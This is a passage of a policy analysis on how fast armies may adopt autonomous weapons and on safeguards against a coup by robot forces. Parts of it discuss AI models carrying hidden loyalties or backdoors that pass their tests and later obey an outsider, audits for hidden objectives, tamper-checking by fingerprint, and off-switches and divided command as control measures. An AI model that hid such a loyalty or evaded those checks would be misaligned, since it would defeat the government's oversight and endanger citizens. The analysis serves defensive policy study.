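The orders also contain little about replacing soldiers. Telle told the Army to add drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units and to fit autonomous systems into existing aviation, armour and supply formations. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig likewise conclude that the Pentagon appears to be integrating autonomy into the services' existing structures rather than replacing them. If the Army follows these orders fully, it will have many more machines by 2028 and more people trained to operate them.

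### AI that speeds up its own adoption

Davidson and colleagues expect faster adoption partly because of rivalry between states. They also expect AI that outperforms human experts. Such AI could design a weapon, write its software, plan its trials and prepare the paperwork, which would shorten any delay caused by skilled people working slowly.

The effect depends on how much of the work AI can take over. If a programme takes *T* years and AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the new total is *T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). If AI could do half the work ten times as fast, the 11 years that GAO found for major weapons would fall to about six. Even infinitely fast AI would only bring the total down to five and a half years, because the other half of the work would still consist of field trials, budget votes, building factories and training troops. If AI could do 90 percent of the work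 ten times as fast, the total would fall to about two years.

Nobody seems to have measured that share for a real weapon, so the calculation can't settle the question. It does show that the sceptic's argument depends on a substantial part of the process staying at human speed. Governments can shorten that part too, as Ukraine did by accepting less thorough trials.

The Pentagon's software rules show how this might work. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 encourages the department's developers to use AI, but requires them to treat its code as "unverified input". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that AI-written code must go through the same reviews and security tests as code written by people. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security, which would surely include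 a drone's targeting.

Human review limits how much AI can speed up software updates, but much of the speedup remains. Suppose a team spends nine weeks writing an update and three weeks reviewing it. If AI writes it in a day, the update takes just over three weeks instead of twelve. Only faster review would then shorten the process much further, and reviewers may face many more updates. Under pressure, they might start approving code they don't fully understand.

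The instruction is also department policy, so the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive parts of it. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn how each one fails. The instruction does require teams to record which models and versions they used, so investigators could later trace a fault or a hidden loyalty to its source. Reviewers look for security weaknesses and logical errors, and they might catch a hidden loyalty in the code, but they would have more trouble finding one inside a trained model.

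AI is therefore likely to speed up some kinds of adoption much more than others. It can help most with the software that would make existing remotely operated robots autonomous, but an army without robots still has to build them. Davidson and colleagues expect AI eventually to run robot factories, but that would be a far larger change than automating coding.

### Who would control the machines

The planned command for autonomous warfare would leave control of autonomous forces divided among several commanders. Hegseth's memo describes a command that would "integrate Service-provided forces in support of geographic combatant commanders", the officers who lead American forces in each part of the world. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A coup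 plotter who led the autonomous warfare command would therefore still need other commanders' help.

West and Strasiser also want each regional commander to choose a different mix of machines. This could make a coup harder, because a plotter would have to take over several systems from different suppliers. But Hegseth's January strategy would reduce variety in the software, because he wants everyone to have the latest AI models, with rapid updates at every level of the force. If many kinds of drone rely on the same model, the people who train it or approve its updates could affect machines under every commander.

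The Senate's proposed command might hold more power in some respects. Its responsibilities would include the "operational employment" of robotic forces as well as training and doctrine, and it could run its own operational tests. Fewer outsiders would then see how the machines behave before units use them. But Congress would set the command's powers in law and control its budget directly.

Control over buying autonomous weapons is already more concentrated than control over using them. The unmanned-systems office reports to the deputy secretary, who is responsible for getting these weapons into service quickly and can also waive the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 for some of them.

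Divided command restrains a president less, because he can give orders to all of these officers. But the Senate must confirm the new command's four-star leader. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice by 7 January, four days after the Democrats take over the Senate, so an obvious loyalist would probably have a difficult hearing.

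## How much protection a delay gives

If armies are slow to adopt robot soldiers, a coup that depends on such soldiers is delayed. But the delay eventually ends, and a war could end it early. How much protection the delay gives therefore depends partly on what a country does in the meantime.

### From a lag to a date

A coup by autonomous forces becomes possible in roughly the year *A* + *L*, where *A* is the year AI can do soldiers' work and *L* is the adoption lag in years. If machines could do the work in 2032 and the army then took ten years to field them widely, such a coup would become possible in 2042. Fielding a guard of a few hundred machines would take less time, and slow adoption would not delay routes to power that need no autonomous weapons.

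Estimates of *A* vary widely. Davidson and colleagues list forecasts of advanced AI from 2023 to 2025, some of them for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as humans at most tasks. The last column of the table below adds a ten-year lag to each forecast.

| Forecaster | Forecast | With a ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AGI possible by 2026 or 2027 | 2036–2037 |
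| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superintelligence possible within a few thousand days of September 2024 (3,000 days end in 2032) | 2042 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Human-level AI 5 to 10 years after 2025 | 2040–2045 |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Human-level AI years away in 2024, if not a decade | up to about 2044 |
| Experts surveyed in 2023 | Median of 2047 to 2116 for AGI, depending on the definition | 2057–2126 |

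The first three forecasters run companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The survey's weakness is that changing the definition of AGI moved its median by 69 years. The first year in Amodei's range is nearly over, and no army has a force that can replace its infantry.

These forecasts also mostly concern cognitive work. An AI that can do a lawyer's job may still be unable to search a building, so *A* for soldiers is probably later than the dates in the table. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to become good at AI research before military research, because AI research is entirely digital. The gap will differ between machines. Steckler thinks the computers and sensors needed for an autonomous aircraft like Anduril's YFQ-44A, which flies alongside crewed fighters, are probably within reach. Small, cheap drones still need major advances in AI models, batteries and computing.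 He suggests the US Army's plan to obtain millions of drones within two or three years may produce many cheap ones with human operators and far fewer large autonomous ones.

The danger begins in year *A* + *L* and continues afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a coup is 1 percent each year once robot forces are in wide use. The table shows the chance of at least one coup by two later dates.

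| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger begins in 2032 | 17% | 50% |
| Danger begins in 2042 | 8% | 44% |
| Danger begins in 2042, and safeguards cut the yearly chance to 0.2% | 2% | 11% |

The ten-year delay halves the risk by 2050 but lowers it by only about five percentage points by 2100. Most of the long-term benefit comes from the safeguards. Even if human soldiers remain for decades, as the strong version of the sceptic's argument holds, the delay mainly protects people alive during those decades unless somebody uses the time to put safeguards in place.

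### When a war cuts the lag short

A single figure for *L* hides the possibility of war. Suppose a country has a 20 percent chance of a major war in some period. Without a war, there is a 5 percent chance that its army adopts autonomous forces widely. With one, there is a 50 percent chance. The total is then

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14.

So the chance of wide autonomy is 14 percent, and 10 of those percentage points come from the war branch. These numbers are also invented, so they are worth changing one at a time.

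| Change | Chance of wide autonomy | Share from the war branch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 71% |
| Chance of war is 5% | 7% | 34% |
| Chance of war is 40% | 23% | 87% |
| Chance of autonomy in war is 25% | 9% | 56% |
| Chance of autonomy in peace is 1% | 11% | 93% |
| Chance of autonomy in peace is 20% | 26% | 38% |

In the original example, the most likely future is peace with slow adoption, at 76 percent, so a study of how long peacetime armies take to buy weapons would correctly find that the lag is usually long. But even proof that wide autonomy never happens in peacetime would only lower its total probability from 14 percent to 10, because the remaining 10 percent comes from war. GAO's 11-year average is useful for estimating the lag in peacetime but is little help in estimating it in war. Peacetime evidence matters more if war is very unlikely, or if peacetime adoption is faster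 than the sceptic thinks.

The 50 percent figure is probably too high for a war fought with the technology of 2026. Ukraine and Russia have fought for almost five years without widely adopting full autonomy. Steckler expects that the United States, in a total war, would also buy large numbers of cheap, less capable machines instead of waiting for the best autonomous ones. But many of today's obstacles to autonomy are technical. After year *A*, the remaining obstacles would be mostly budgets, reviews and habits, which a war does a lot to remove. The same war could therefore shorten the lag much more in 2040 than in 2027.

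The length of the war matters too, because a war that ended in six months might be over before the factories had delivered much. A long crisis might have more effect than a short war, and Davidson and colleagues include cold wars among the threats that could lead to rushed deployment. If the probability of such a crisis is 20 percent, with a 20 percent chance of wide autonomy if it happens, and the probability of calm is 60 percent, the total chance of wide autonomy rises to 17 percent, with only 3 of those points coming from the calm branch.

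None of these totals is the chance of a coup, because a country with robot soldiers may never have anyone who tries to misuse them. War could also affect the chance of a coup. Davidson and colleagues cite research linking coups to political instability, and a wartime leader often has emergency powers. But a war can also unite a country, which would make a coup harder. If a coup followed wide autonomy 1 percent of the time in peace and 4 percent of the time in war, the overall chance would be 0.44 percent, with about nine-tenths of it from the war branch.

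### Whether slowness can backfire

An army that adopts little autonomy in peacetime might adopt a lot quickly once a war starts. It would then have few experienced testers, no settled rules, and officers who had never commanded autonomous systems. On this view, the delay that sceptics find reassuring makes the eventual adoption more dangerous.

There is good evidence that haste produces bad weapons. Steckler recounts that the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production in the Second World War before testing was complete, and lost more of the aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire. In the early 2000s the Army gave soldiers untested body armour. Rushing also doesn't always save time. Lockheed began work on the THAAD missile defence system in 1992 and later blamed years of failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control. The first system entered service in 2008.

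Rules tend to come later than weapons. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to start seriously developing new doctrine for fighting insurgents. Replicator gave units drones in peacetime without any new doctrine for using them. Steckler worries about soldiers' lives and lost battles, and he doesn't discuss coups. The greatest coup risk would come from other omissions. A hurried army might give every machine the same AI model without checking it for hidden loyalties, and let one headquarters command the whole force because that was quickest to set up.

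War doesn't always speed up adoption, though. Troops in Iraq urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. The United States was not fighting for survival there, so the case is weak evidence about a total war, but it suggests that the lag would largely persist in many wars.

The opposing view is that delay gives a country time to learn and legislate. Davidson and colleagues want some delay themselves, writing that armed forces should not deploy AI systems until they are far more robust than they were in 2025, because a single bad response from a weapon could be catastrophic. An army that adopts autonomy slowly can also learn from other countries' accidents before it has many autonomous machines of its own.

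But legislatures are also slow. In 2023, members of both American parties sought a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Few cases for regulation are easier. Yet the ban was still only a proposal three years later, when the Senate committee's June 2026 draft of the defence bill included a categorical version, according to the Arms Control Association. Rules on who may command a robot battalion would be more complicated and would take power away from people who now have it.

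The two views are compatible if a country fields autonomous weapons slowly but prepares for them quickly. It could test small numbers of machines, train inspectors and pass laws long before it needed a large force. If war came, it could then expand testing and inspection along with production. Slow adoption backfires if the country is just as slow to test the weapons and pass laws.

The deadline for this work may also come earlier than the lag suggests. Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and it could do so through hacking or political strategy before year *A*. The adoption lag gives extra time only for safeguards that concern weapons.

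### Safeguards that could use the time

Four of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose deal directly with military AI. Published American policy as of early December 2026, shown in the last column, includes none of the four as a protection against coups, and there is no public sign that another government has gone further.

| Safeguard | What it must prevent | Who could remove it | American policy |
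|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that put the law above a commander | A commander using them against the government | Whoever trains or updates them, and the officials who give those people their instructions | AI must operate lawfully, but no rule tells a weapon to refuse an order |
| Several suppliers | One company hiding a loyalty in most of the force | Procurement officials, or a company so far ahead that nobody buys from its rivals | Agencies must be able to use several vendors |
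| Audits for hidden loyalties | Machines that pass their tests and later obey an outsider | A company that denies access, or officials who skip the audit | No public requirement |
| Limits on the force one person can direct | One person commanding enough machines for a coup | The president or the defense secretary, unless the limit is in a statute | No public limit |

#### Obeying the law

A machine that puts the law first has to refuse an illegal order even when a general insists that it is legal. Someone must therefore decide how the machine interprets the law. Davidson and colleagues consider three methods and find a danger in each. Following the intentions of whoever wrote the machine's rules gives those people too much power. If the machine defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on the text alone, a plotter can look for a loophole, perhaps with an AI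 adviser's help.

They also suggest, more tentatively, a simpler rule that fully autonomous weapons must never fire on the country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to deal with any insurrection. Inspectors could test this rule more easily than general obedience to the law, but a plotter might still tell the weapons that protesters were foreign fighters.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 calls for AI that respects the chain of command, which it defines as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective". A lawyer could argue that an order to arrest the legislature falls outside this definition. But the memorandum doesn't specify whether the AI should make that judgment or leave it to the officer giving the order. The Senate draft would require weapons to comply with international law, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. The defense secretary can change Pentagon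 policy, and he or his commanders can change many rules of engagement.

#### Buying from several suppliers

Having several weapons suppliers helps only if their products don't all run on the same AI model. Davidson and colleagues therefore want countries to use several AI developers, as well as several manufacturers, for their weapons.

The White House memorandum criticises earlier administrations for depending on single vendors. It gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. The aim is to get better technology and a supply that nobody can cut off. An agency could comply by offering staff several chatbots, even if all its drones ran on one model.

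The memorandum's order to cancel some contracts also limits which suppliers the government can use. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the order as covering AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contract terms would be among the most durable safeguards, because a government can't change them without the company's agreement. But the government can drop the company instead.

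#### Looking for hidden loyalties

An audit for hidden loyalties looks for goals that a model doesn't reveal. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, who gave teams of auditors a model with a hidden objective. Teams that could examine its training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. An army that buys a finished model without seeing how the company trained it would be in the same position as the team that failed.

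Auditors also need to know that nobody has changed the model since they examined it. Engineers can compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if the model changes, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. Regularly checking the model against those copies would reveal tampering, but not a loyalty the model already had when the engineers took the fingerprint.

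The public part of the White House memorandum tells officials to develop standard tests for national-security AI and bars companies from materially modifying systems the government depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The approval rule would help against a company that tried to add a hidden loyalty through an update, but not if the loyalty was there from the start or the official approving the update was part of the plot. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may contain stricter checks.

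#### Dividing command

Davidson and colleagues describe two ways to limit one person's control. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general could use a large force only through them. Or a large group of machines could act together but need approval from several people, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders to such a group.

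The protection from the first method depends heavily on the size of the groups. If each officer may command 100 machines, a plotter who wants 2,000 needs 20 officers, few enough to choose individually. If each may command only 10, he needs 200, but the army loses much of the personnel savings that made autonomy attractive. The second method would work for a decision to occupy a city but would be far too slow for shooting down a missile. An army could limit it to large operations on the country's own territory, where a coup would take place.

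Davidson and colleagues also propose a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the machine's AI. The Senate draft similarly requires that people be able to stop a weapon, and it adds a fail-safe for taking manual control. An off-switch protects the country only if somebody outside the plot can use it. If only the president controls it, it can stop the machines in a coup by a rebellious colonel but not in one by the president.

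### Keeping the safeguards

A safeguard adopted in calm years has to hold up when someone later wants to remove it. The Department of Homeland Security's AI policy shows how easy removal might be, because its prohibitions can be waived. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer grants the waivers, must record the reasons and can't authorise a breach of the law or of government-wide policy. But in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that a rule with its own off switch is not a rule, and points out that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress and no expiry date.

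Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but argue for adopting them anyway. Removing some safeguards would hurt other powerful people, who could resist. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. A rule that such a leader could abolish with effort might still prevent that chance from arising. This is plausible for a president who drifts towards an executive coup, but less so for an officer who has already decided to act.

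Congress becomes somewhat more likely to write such safeguards into law in January 2027. The Senate draft largely follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Greenberg Traurig reports that Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Democrats have also promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts, according to The Legal 500. But a limit on the president's control of autonomous weapons would still need either his signature or many Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and by mid-November Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, 55 Senate seats.
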